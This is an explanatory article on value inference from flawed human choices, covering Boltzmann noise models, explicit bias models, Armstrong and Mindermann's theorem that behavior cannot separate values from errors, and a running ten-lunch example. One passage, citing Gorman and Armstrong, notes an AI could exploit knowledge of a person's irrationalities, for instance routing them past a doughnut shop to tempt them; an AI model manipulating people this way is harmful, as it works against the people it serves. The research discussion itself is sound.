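# Human irrationality in value inference: noise models, explicit error models and limited agency

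## What it means to infer values from imperfect choices

Value inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. A learner (the program or researcher doing the inference) starts with a record of behavior, such as the routes someone drives or the lunches they eat, and produces a numerical description of what that person values. To do this, the learner must assume some particular way that values lead to behavior. The assumption has to account for mistakes, because people forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge their options. A learner that makes a different assumption can infer different values from the same record.

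*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares two research traditions that grew up around this task. Economists estimate preferences to predict what people would do under unprecedented conditions. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars heavily, with so little variation that researchers could not tell from past sales what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish consumers want from a car and used those preferences to compute how they would respond. Computer scientists came to the task from robotics. They can train a machine to pursue a goal they know how to score, but nobody has a formula for scoring scrambled eggs, so they estimate the score from people who scramble eggs well. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues fitted a model with 360 million parameters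 to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

### Policies, utilities and error models

A policy is a rule that gives a person's action, or the probabilities of their possible actions, in every situation. The rule covers situations that never came up, so a learner normally sees only part of it. A utility function assigns a number to each whole history, with higher numbers for histories the person values more. A reward function scores single steps, assigning a number to each action in each situation. The sum of the rewards along a history, usually with later rewards discounted, is a utility.

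The error model is the assumed link from a person's values to their behavior, mistakes included. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the name "planner" for it and define it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π:

p(R) = π

For a flawless reasoner, the planner p returns the best possible policy for the reward R. For anyone else it returns a worse policy, and p includes whatever makes it worse, such as bad memory, haste or weak resolve. A learner with a lifetime of observations would know the policy π very well, but it would still need p to infer R from π. Nobody can observe p directly, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior alone cannot determine how to divide π into p and R.

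An alternative is to skip the division and copy π directly. Computer scientists call this imitation learning, and it works well when data are abundant and new situations resemble old ones, as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes. A faithful copy also reproduces the person's mistakes, so it can predict what someone will eat for lunch but is not much use for helping them eat the way they would like to.

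Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover the reward function R from behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Assuming optimality is already an error model, in which the person makes no errors. Even under that assumption, they found that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. Later methods allow some randomness in the person's decisions, and "optimal plus decision noise" remains the usual assumption.

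Inverse planning has its roots in psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, open with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically toward the place she was always heading for. She may have changed her mind, or she may have just dropped a letter in a mailbox and be rushing off to her next errand. An observer can choose among such stories by running a model of planning backwards: which goals would lead a roughly sensible planner to take this path? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the question exact:

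P(values, beliefs, errors | actions) ∝ P(actions | values, beliefs, errors) × P(values, beliefs, errors)

The left side is the probability of a whole explanation given the observed actions. It is proportional to how well the explanation predicts those actions, multiplied by how plausible the explanation was beforehand. Baker and colleagues stress that the problem is ill-posed. A few observed steps fit many combinations of goals and thoughts, so the inference depends heavily on the prior plausibilities.

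The terms "inverse reinforcement learning" and "inverse planning" overlap, and Baker and colleagues treat them as near-synonyms. When researchers separate them, as in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), inverse reinforcement learning recovers only rewards, while inverse planning also models the hidden thinking between a reward and an action.

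### Slips and systematic errors

Suppose someone prefers tea but, one morning in ten, presses the coffee button by accident. More observation corrects for random slips like this. Three mornings of choices might mislead a learner, but a year of them includes roughly 330 teas and 35 coffees, with no pattern to the coffee days, and a learner that allows for a little randomness will rank tea first.

Now suppose the same person wrongly believes that the machine puts milk, which they cannot drink, in the tea, and so presses the coffee button every morning. This is a systematic error, a mistake that recurs in the same circumstances. A learner concludes that a person likes coffee because they keep choosing it when tea is also available, and this error produces the same pattern of choices. Random slips average out over time, but after a year of this error the record holds 365 coffees, and each further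 morning makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that predicts the person will smoke tomorrow will nearly always be right, but it may still be wrong about what the person values. Predictive accuracy is the usual test of a model of behavior, but it can miss this kind of error.

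Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that this failure is routine in commercial software, because designers train algorithms on what users do and treat it as what users want. One of their examples is retirement saving. Employees save more when the deductions come out of future raises than when they reduce present income. A learner trained on data from the first arrangement would infer that people like to save a lot, and one trained on data from the second would infer that they like to save little, even if the people were the same. Another example is Netflix, whose users tend to add highbrow films to their watch lists and then stream the lowbrow ones that the service recommends.

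The saving example is more convincing than the Netflix one, because one could reply that what people watch shows their real taste and their list shows a flattering self-image. Experiments help a little. Morewedge and colleagues cite one in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards the users spent 22 percent less time on the site than before and reported greater well-being, which suggests that habit accounted for part of their earlier use. The month away may also have changed what they liked.

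### Ten lunches

A small example can help compare error models. A person says they want to eat healthily. Over ten days, they choose a doughnut for lunch on the two days when their route passes the doughnut shop, and a salad on the eight days when a doughnut would mean a detour.

The doughnuts may reflect the person's values. Perhaps they enjoy a doughnut now and then, enough to stop for one but not enough to go looking, and healthy eating is only one of the things they care about. The choice could also have been an absent-minded slip, or a lapse of will in which the person set out to have salad, smelled the shop, gave in and later regretted it. Or the person may have held a mistaken belief, such as that the salad bar had closed early that day or that these doughnuts were healthier than they are.

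The route a navigation assistant should choose in a person's interest tomorrow depends on why they stopped for doughnuts. If they value doughnuts, a route past the shop would be a small kindness. If they had a lapse of willpower, the assistant should avoid the shop. If they acted on a mistaken belief, it should correct the belief and leave the route unchanged. If they stopped by accident, it doesn't need to do anything.

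Counting the choices does not settle the matter, because the result depends on which days are counted. Salad leads eight to two over all ten days, but doughnuts lead two to nothing over the days when the shop was on the way. The timing is some evidence against purely random slips. There are 45 ways to pick two days out of ten, so if slips were equally likely every day, two slips would fall on exactly the two shop days one time in 45. This is hardly evidence against slips that a nearby shop triggers, and two doughnuts are weak evidence for any conclusion. The timing also does not help distinguish the remaining explanations, because a liking for doughnuts, a temptation and a false belief can all depend on the shop being close.

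The person's own statement is also evidence, but Morewedge and colleagues warn against replacing behavior with what people say, since decades of psychological research show that people often cannot explain their own preferences.

Evans and colleagues published a similar example, in which an agent on a small grid map made three trips, two ending at a Donut Store and one at a Vegetarian Cafe. Their model, which allowed for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A model without temptation inferred that the agent preferred the Donut Store and treated the cafe trip as noise. When 50 human subjects saw the same three trips, 54 percent judged that the agent preferred the cafe, with a margin of seven points either way. That is too close to an even split to claim that people generally recognize the temptation, but subjects who simply counted trips would have clearly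 favored the Donut Store.

### Bounded rationality

People often have good reasons for falling short of the best choice. The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for this idea in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality*. Economists of the time described a person who had complete information about the options, foresaw the consequences perfectly and could work out which option was best. In 1955, Simon had set out to replace this person with one whose behavior fits the information and computing capacity that living creatures actually have. In one of his examples, playing chess perfectly by calculation would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and he saw no reason to expect everyday problems to be any easier to solve.

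Thinking also takes time and effort. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who had to bet money on a remote digit of π. Decision theory, strictly applied, requires them to compute the digit, even if the computation would cost more than the prize. In that case guessing is the better decision, but a learner that ignored the cost of computation would record the guess as an error.

Simon proposed *satisficing*, in which a person looks through the options until one meets a preset standard, the aspiration level, and then stops. This gives a fifth reading of the lunches. Suppose the person takes the first acceptable lunch on their way, which is a salad on most days and a doughnut on the two shop days. They are not tempted or misinformed, and they don't like doughnuts more than salad. A sensible habit of saving effort would then have produced a regular pattern in the record, which a careless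 learner could mistake for a taste.

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) distinguishes bounded rationality in Simon's sense from bounded optimality. A boundedly optimal agent does at least as well as any other agent with the same computing resources. A satisficer, which is boundedly rational in Simon's sense, may do worse. This makes value inference harder, because a learner given the exact limits of a person's memory and time would still have to infer how well the person used them.

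### Three treatments of error

The noise treatment assumes that people usually choose what they value more and otherwise err at random. A single number, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably they choose the better option. In the most common version, the Boltzmann model, mistakes are also rarer when they lose more value. The treatment needs very little knowledge of psychology and works with almost any kind of data, which largely explains its popularity. Its weakness, as the tea and coffee case shows, is that a learner that expects only random errors treats a recurring error as evidence of the person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference.

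The explicit approach includes particular errors, such as impatience or false beliefs, in the error model. The learner then estimates values, beliefs and the strength of each bias together, as Evans and colleagues did with the Donut Store, and can report that several explanations remain possible. This requires someone to know beforehand which errors people make and what form they take. The learner can't identify an error that the model leaves out. A longer list of errors also has a drawback, because each added bias is one more way to explain the same ten lunches.

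The agency treatment looks for the goal that a policy pursues best relative to how complicated that goal is to describe. The pursuit can be imperfect, so a person counts as an agent to a limited but nonzero degree. The approach comes from Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a program of mathematical research on intelligent agents that includes a tentative score, in bits, for how strongly a policy pursues some goal. Kosoy attributes irrational behavior to limited computing power or information, to errors that vanish as conditions improve, and to noise or other effects from outside the person's reasoning. She does not think it reveals anything fundamental about what people prefer. Her main argument is that people recognize irrational behavior as irrational, and that they behave differently once they learn about it, unless the matter is too minor to bother with.

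Smokers are a hard case for that argument. Most want to quit, as Morewedge and colleagues observe, and many keep smoking even though they know this about themselves. Kosoy could reply that addiction is one of the effects from outside the reasoning, but then much depends on where someone decides the reasoning ends. She also suspects that much of the research on irrational behavior would not replicate. This looks too pessimistic for at least one well-known bias, loss aversion. A 2024 meta-analysis cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found that losses weigh on people nearly twice as heavily as equal gains, somewhat less than the original estimate of 2.25 times, though some experiments find no such effect in people's choices. Kosoy leaves open how to treat preferences that shift over time, of the kind that might explain the doughnuts. She writes that the framework may need an extension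 to handle them, or that it may be enough to model a person as one agent with one goal.

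## Why behavior alone does not separate values from errors

Suppose a learner knew a person's entire policy and everything about their surroundings. It could predict whatever the person would do, and watching them further would teach it nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the learner still could not work out what the person values unless it also assumed something about the person's values or mistakes.

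In their setup, the policy π picks a single action in each situation, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. An error model p and a reward function R are *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy under some error model. To prove it, let p return π for every reward function. Someone who eats salad except when the doughnut shop is on the way might therefore love salad, love doughnuts or care only about collecting stamps, because for each of these preferences some error model produces the same lunches.

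This is worse than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found for people who make no errors. Part of that ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change a person's preferences. A learner can resolve the rest by observing optimal behavior in enough different environments. If the person may be irrational, observing more environments doesn't necessarily help, because an unknown error model can also account for whatever the person does in them.

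Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage as regret, the value an assistant loses by following a given policy instead of the best policy for the person's true reward function. They use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) that every policy has, under some reward function, at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. A learner that cannot rule out any reward function therefore cannot rule out regret this large. This is a worst-case result, and it leaves open how probable the bad reward function is.

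### Three degenerate explanations

Many compatible pairs are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three that they call degenerate. We can apply these to the ten lunches if we treat the pattern as the person's whole policy, which is to have a doughnut when the shop is on the way and a salad otherwise.

In one degenerate pair, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and the error model picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair implies that the person wants a doughnut on shop days and a salad on other days, and has never made a mistake.

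Another explanation is that the person values nothing. Every lunch has a reward of 0, and the error model follows the same policy regardless of reward, so the person eats doughnuts and salads mechanically.

The last describes a perfect minimizer. The reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. Under the error model, the person always takes the action with the lowest reward, so all ten lunch choices were mistakes.

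| Explanation | What the person values | Mistakes in ten lunches | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimizer | A doughnut on shop days, a salad on other days | None | Leave the lunches alone |
| Values nothing | Nothing | None, since no lunch is worse than another | Anything |
| Perfect minimizer | A salad on shop days, a doughnut on other days | Ten | Swap every lunch for the other one |

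All three predict the same lunches, so no further lunch could count against any of them.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The usual defense against contrived explanations is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler ones. Its formal version measures an explanation's description complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and halves the explanation's prior probability for each additional bit. This would help here if it favored "wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation" over the three absurd explanations.

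A degenerate pair can be only slightly more complex than the policy, because a programmer who has the policy can build one by adding a few symbols. For the person who values nothing, the error model is "ignore the reward and do π" and the reward is zero. For the perfect optimizer, the reward is "one point for doing what π does" and the error model is "take the action with the most points". No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running p on R produces the policy. Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe, and converting between the policy and a pair takes 50 bits in either direction. Then every compatible pair needs at least 999,950 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,050.

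Armstrong and Mindermann state the result as follows. If (p, R) is the simplest pair compatible with the policy, and (p′, R′) is any of the three degenerate pairs, then

K(p′, R′) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the most that the conversions can add. The theorem assumes a programming language in which c is small, which they call a reasonable language. They need the assumption because description complexity depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation has the one-symbol name "0" and every other explanation is enormously long.

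They also prove that simplicity cannot tell a reward function from its opposite. For any error model p, let −p be the error model that flips the sign of the reward and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Flipping the reward as well cancels the change:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The pair (−p, −R) is therefore compatible whenever (p, R) is, and their complexities differ by at most c. For example, if one explanation is that the person values health but gives in when the shop is close, the negated explanation is that the person wants to be unhealthy but is so bad at it that they succeed only on the two shop days. Negated pairs are more troubling than the degenerate pairs because they keep all the psychological detail of the original and reverse only what the person wants.

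Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to measures that count running time as well as length, although for two of the three degenerate pairs they have to assume that the error model has access to the reward function's code. Another suggestion is to require the error model and the reward function to be about equally complex, but a learner could meet that requirement by treating the person as valuing nothing in some situations and as a perfect optimizer in the others.

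### How strong the result is

These proofs show that absurd explanations are close in complexity to the simplest one. They don't establish how complex the reasonable explanation is, meaning the one that fits human judgments about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that it is considerably more complex. A reasonable explanation has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A complete error model would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and specify how strong it is in each person. Armstrong's *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that preferences and biases together contain more information than behavior does, so the additional information must come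 from another source.

People also disagree about what is rational. Slovic and Tversky asked people which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and got different answers. Some people changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The conjecture is the weaker part of the argument, because an explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate complicated behavior. If brains contain something like goals and a flawed planner, a program describing both might be the simplest account of the policy, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. Even so, the mirror image would still be within c bits of that program's length.

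That margin is small only if c is small. Under a prior that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, a difference of 20 bits makes the shorter explanation about a million times as probable. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft for the NeurIPS 2018 conference objected that the constant could be large and asked for an upper bound, but expected the central claim to hold. The later version still relies on intuition for how small c should be. Even a large c would not be enough to make Occam's razor work, because the shorter explanation could still be wrong.

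Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, complains that readers tend to treat the theorem as either irrelevant or proof that nobody can know anything. The theorem does not imply that people have no values, and it does not prevent a learner from predicting behavior or people from judging each other's motives, which they do all the time with a fair amount of agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about values and rationality that people did not learn from observation alone.

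Asking the person does not solve the problem. The person with the ten lunches says they want to eat healthily, but saying so is one more action in the policy. A perfect optimizer of "do exactly this" would value making that statement, just as a politician may value making a promise without meaning it. The statement is evidence that the person values health only if the learner assumes that people usually mean what they say.

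Looking inside the person might help more, because the theorem concerns only outward behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could read her decision procedure could see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence. But they would still have to know which part of her brain represented the cards, because neurons are not labeled.

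### Christiano's easy problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must produce a reasonable approximation, in any form, of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

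His main reason is that the table already passes the usual test of predictive accuracy, but a machine that followed it would only mimic the person. To do better than the person, the machine needs an error model to identify which parts of their behavior to discard, and predictive accuracy is not a basis for choosing one.

The lookup table for the ten lunches might show that the person buys a salad when told the salad bar is open, which suggests they had wrongly believed it was closed. It might also show that they are glad of the doughnut if asked at one o'clock and regret it if asked at three. These entries would be useful, but someone would still have to decide whether informed choices reveal values better than uninformed ones, and whether to trust the answer given at one or at three.

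Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is about right. His example is driving from one place to another, the same task for which Barnes and colleagues improved Google's routes. He doubts that the approach would work for designing a city or running a company. He thinks cognitive science might eventually settle the matter, but is more likely to show that the question was not well defined. His argument rests partly on the lack of progress so far, which is weaker support than a proof, but it does not depend on any measure of simplicity.

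### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot deduce these from observation. They compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. The comparison is a little loose, since what a person wants is arguably a fact about them, but both inferences need an extra premise. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple assumptions would be enough and that data could supply the rest.

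Armstrong's examples include "people are at least weakly rational" and a label marking a particular case of anchoring as a bias. In his optimistic scenario, a handful of such labels teaches an algorithm roughly what a preference is. It can then use psychology papers and novels as information about preferences, rather than just as more human behavior to predict. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste. An algorithm would then sort the labeled cases correctly but make mistakes on other cases, and greater intelligence would not fix this.

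Another possible assumption, from *Learning (meta-)preferences*, is that something counts as a bias only if the person endorses calling it one. If the person with the ten lunches agrees that the doughnuts were lapses, they count as lapses. This is appealing because it leaves the decision with the person. However, an AI could influence the answer through its choice of questions, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing just the order of questions changes how people assess their own values.

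Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI that mistakes irrationalities for values will optimize for them. They add that correct knowledge of irrationalities is also dangerous, because it lets an AI exploit people. For example, an assistant that knows when someone gives in to doughnuts can use this knowledge to help them avoid the shop or to tempt them by routing them past it.

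Replacing demonstrations with human feedback, such as ratings of a machine's behavior, does not remove the need for an assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as a difficulty for learning from demonstrations. But in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that learning from feedback also requires a model of how people form the preferences they express, so they studied whether researchers could influence people to express preferences as the model assumes. Others try to learn the error model from data, but one early attempt that Armstrong and Mindermann describe still starts by assuming that people are close to noisily rational.

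### What each treatment assumes

The noise model assumes that people usually choose what they value more. This rules out the perfect minimizer and the person who values nothing, who would choose lunches at random instead of following a pattern. It does not rule out the perfect optimizer of "do exactly this", which fits a noise model with hardly any noise. To exclude that explanation, a researcher has to restrict the reward function, for instance by requiring that a doughnut be worth the same on every route. If there is also a penalty for detours, then under the model, the lunches indicate that the person likes doughnuts, but not enough to justify the extra walk.

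Explicit error models make a similar assumption and add particular errors, such as the temptation in Evans and colleagues' model. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues assume a person who alternates between planning and acting, and whose plans can therefore fail. A researcher who includes temptation has already decided that giving in to it is a mistake. They could not have learned this from the lunch record, because the same two doughnuts are compatible with a person who values spontaneity.

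The agency treatment assumes that its score for goals, which rises with skilled pursuit and falls with complexity, identifies a person's values. The goal attributed to a perfect minimizer scores poorly on skill because the minimizer is very bad at pursuing it, and "do exactly this" is penalized for complexity because it contains the whole policy. Kosoy's reply to the theorem relies on this assumed link between values and competence. Smokers are a hard case here too, since someone who never runs out of cigarettes may be far better at smoking than at quitting.

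## Errors as random noise: the Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model turns the assumption that people usually choose what they value more into a formula. If option a has value V(a), the probability that a person chooses it is

P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / Σ_b exp(β V(b))

where exp(x) means e to the power x, the sum runs over all the available options b, and β is the rationality parameter. The formula comes from physics, where it gives the probability that a particle has a certain energy at a certain temperature. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, list a long run of research groups that converged on it, with different motivations, once computer scientists stopped assuming that people act optimally.

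Dividing one option's probability by another's gives a simpler form:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β (V(a) − V(b)))

The odds depend only on β and the difference in value. Here is how often a person picks the better of two options:

| β | Better by 1 unit | Better by 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.99% |
| Infinity | 100% | 100% |

When the rationality parameter is zero, the person chooses at random regardless of value, and when it is infinite, they never choose the worse option. In between, they make mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake.

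A lunch is a single choice. On a drive, each turn is good or bad because of where it leads, so the model needs a value for a turn that includes the rest of the journey. The optimal Q-function, Q*(s, a), supplies one. It is the total reward a person can expect if they take action a in situation s and then act perfectly from there on. The sequential model is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a))

In this model, the person may make a mistake at any step, yet they evaluate each action as if they would make no mistakes afterward. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes a self-consistent version in which the person's estimates allow for their own later mistakes, although more than one policy can satisfy this definition. Another common version rewards the person for keeping their behavior random, which favors plans that can tolerate a mistake. *Partial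 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this version with a traveler who takes a slower direct train because the faster route involves connections they might miss.

### Three justifications

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. If someone picks salad over a doughnut four times out of five, they should still pick four salads for every doughnut when soup is added to the menu. It follows that each option has a positive number for its desirability, and that people choose each option with probability proportional to its number. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) shows that if desirability is an exponential function of reward, Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann formula. The exponential is an assumption beyond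 Luce's axiom, and the axiom doesn't explain why people choose inconsistently.

Economists usually derive the formula from random utility models, in which a person adds a random term to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. Daniel McFadden showed that the Boltzmann formula follows if the random terms have an extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like shape. In *Logit with multiple alternatives*, Bierlaire lists the other conditions, which are that the terms must be independent across options and people and must all have the same spread. A narrow spread corresponds to a high β.

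Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun start from the cost of thinking. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), a person begins with default probabilities p₀, which describe what they would do without any deliberation, and deliberation moves them to new probabilities p. The cost of the move depends on how far p is from p₀. Ortega and Braun assume that the cost of reaching an outcome depends only on how probable it was, that costs of successive steps add up, and that improbable outcomes cost more to reach. Only a logarithm satisfies all of this. Narrowing eight equally likely options down to one, for example, costs three times as much as narrowing two down to one. The person then chooses p to maximize expected value minus cost:

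Σ p(a) V(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a) / p₀(a))

The price of a unit of information is 1/β. To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero, with a constant λ that keeps the probabilities adding up to one:

V(a) − (1/β) [log(p(a) / p₀(a)) + 1] − λ = 0

Solving for p(a) gives

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(β V(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all options. If the person starts out indifferent, so that p₀ is the same for every option, it cancels and leaves the Boltzmann formula.

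This makes the noise model an account of bounded rationality. A person with a finite β does as well as anyone could with the same limit on information processing. This fits the definition of computational rationality that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi quote, which is choosing what has the highest expected utility after accounting for the computation required. In Ortega and Braun's account, the person considers options at random until time runs out and takes the best one so far. The person therefore doesn't have to work out the best compromise between value and thought, which might be harder than finding the best option. An observer describes the result with the formula, in which β plays the role of the number of options considered. Their proof of this is less informative than it sounds, because it bounds the difference between the formula and the random search tightly only when the number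 of options considered is large, and by then both pick the best option nearly every time.

An unusual choice means different things under different justifications. Under random utility, the person who chose a doughnut may have wanted one that day for reasons the observer couldn't see, in which case it wasn't a mistake. Under Ortega and Braun's account, the salad was better and the person didn't think long enough to notice. An assistant should respect the choice of a doughnut in the first case and suggest a salad in the second, but the two accounts assign the same probabilities to the same choices.

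### The ten lunches with noise

Suppose a learner ignores the route and pools all ten lunches. The person chose salad eight times and a doughnut twice, so the estimated odds are four to one:

exp(β (V(salad) − V(doughnut))) = 8/2 = 4

Taking logarithms gives a value gap of ln 4 / β. At β = 1, the salad is worth about 1.39 units more than the doughnut. At β = 10 the gap is 0.14, and at β = 0.1 it is 13.9. Someone who mildly prefers salad and chooses carefully produces the same record as someone who strongly prefers it and chooses carelessly. The lunches identify only the product of β and the gap, and they do so imprecisely, with a conventional 95 percent interval of about −0.2 to 2.9.

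Researchers usually fix β at 1 and treat this as a choice of units, which is often harmless. If a learner infers the value of lunches and of minutes spent walking with the same β, a wrong β scales both values by the same factor, so the trade-off between them stays right. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a wrong β leaves the learner's ranking of all possible policies unchanged. They also prove that any other mismatch between the Boltzmann model and actual behavior can make part of the ranking wrong. The choice of units does matter when comparing people, because if Ann picks salad more consistently than Bob, she may like it more or may just pay more attention at lunch.

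The pooled estimate also depends on the assumption that the person has no habitual leaning toward either lunch. In Ortega and Braun's formula, someone who values the two lunches equally but reaches for salad 80 percent of the time out of habit would produce the same eight salads and two doughnuts. A learner that ignores habit would mistake this for a preference. Cundy and Filan give a similar case, in which someone crossing a city chooses between walking and a taxi and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. It would be wrong to infer that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

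If the reward may instead depend on the route, the learner estimates one gap for shop days and another for other days. The person chose a doughnut on both shop days, and a larger gap in favor of doughnuts always makes that outcome more probable, so the best-fitting gap for those days is infinite. A common correction for small samples adds half a choice to each option's count. With this correction and β = 1, doughnuts lead by ln(2.5/0.5), or 1.6 units, on shop days, and salad leads by ln(8.5/0.5), or 2.8 units, on other days.

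The learner concludes that the person values doughnuts when near the shop. The data favor this model, which takes the route into account and can give this exact sequence of lunches a probability close to 1, over the pooled model, which gives it at most 0.0067. But a model in which the shop tempts the person would fit equally well.

More data would make the learner more confident. If a fifth of the days in a year are shop days and the person has a doughnut on all 73 of them, the corrected gap grows from 1.6 to 5.0. As with the daily coffee, the Boltzmann model treats repetition in the same circumstances as evidence of value.

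Skalse and Abate show exactly when this works. Suppose a learner needs to know only which actions are best, and the person takes every action at least occasionally. Then the Boltzmann model gives the right answer if and only if the person's most frequent action in every situation is the one that is best for them. Mistakes need not follow the Boltzmann formula. They can be common or rare, and large mistakes can be more frequent than small ones, as long as the best action is still the most frequent. A systematic error breaks the condition by making another action the most frequent. If the person with the ten lunches values health more than doughnuts even on shop days, the condition fails on those days, and no positive β can fix it, because the model treats the most frequent choice as the best one for every positive β.

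### Options that are nearly the same

Luce's assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on the rest of the menu is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The best-known counterexample, which TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* retells, concerns a traveler choosing between a car and a bus. Suppose the traveler likes them equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses red and leaves the others blue. The Boltzmann formula now treats the car, the red bus and the blue bus as three equally good options and gives each a probability of a third, so it predicts that repainting the buses reduces the traveler's use of the car from a half to a third.

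This distorts inferred values as well as predictions. For example, someone who likes salad and doughnuts equally might visit a café that offers one salad and three doughnuts that differ only in icing color. If they decide between salad and doughnut before looking at the icing, they will choose salad half the time and each doughnut a sixth of the time. A Boltzmann learner that treats these as four separate options will infer that they value salad more than each doughnut by ln 3 / β, because they choose it three times as often.

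The older repair is to group similar options. In random utility terms, whatever makes a traveler dislike the red bus today probably applies to the blue bus too, so the random terms are not independent. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, gives each group its own amount of noise, and the car's share becomes

P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^(μ/μ_b))

where μ_b measures how consistently the traveler chooses between the buses and μ how consistently they choose overall. When the two are equal, the car's share is a third, as before. As μ_b grows, it returns to a half. The researcher still has to decide what belongs in a group, and this is hard when the options shade into one another, as the possible paths of a hand or a car do.

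Bobu and colleagues designed LESS for such cases. It divides each option's weight by how crowded its neighborhood is. For a finite menu,

P(a) ∝ exp(β V(a)) / Σ_b s(a, b)

where s(a, b) measures how similar a and b are, from 1 for identical options to nearly 0 for very different ones. The three doughnuts at the café each have a crowding of about 3, so together they count as one option, and salad gets its half back.

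To test LESS on people, Bobu and colleagues showed online participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asked them to choose a short path around it. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 percent went left. Another group saw the same grid with two more equally short paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 percent of this group would go left, and LESS predicted that the share would stay at 47.5 percent. The actual share was 41 percent, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, the second group had only 37 people, and the extra paths may still have drawn some of them to the right. Participants also favored one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

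In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that a Boltzmann learner infers too little from a path with many similar alternatives and too much from an unusual one. LESS corrected this when the simulated people chose according to LESS, but the Boltzmann learner did better when they chose according to the Boltzmann formula. Twelve people then guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for instance to keep it away from a laptop. Inferences from one person's laptop demonstration varied less under LESS than under the Boltzmann model when the learner compared the demonstration with a small sample of alternative paths, but this advantage disappeared with 300 or more alternatives. When the learner combined all twelve demonstrations, inferences were less consistent under LESS.

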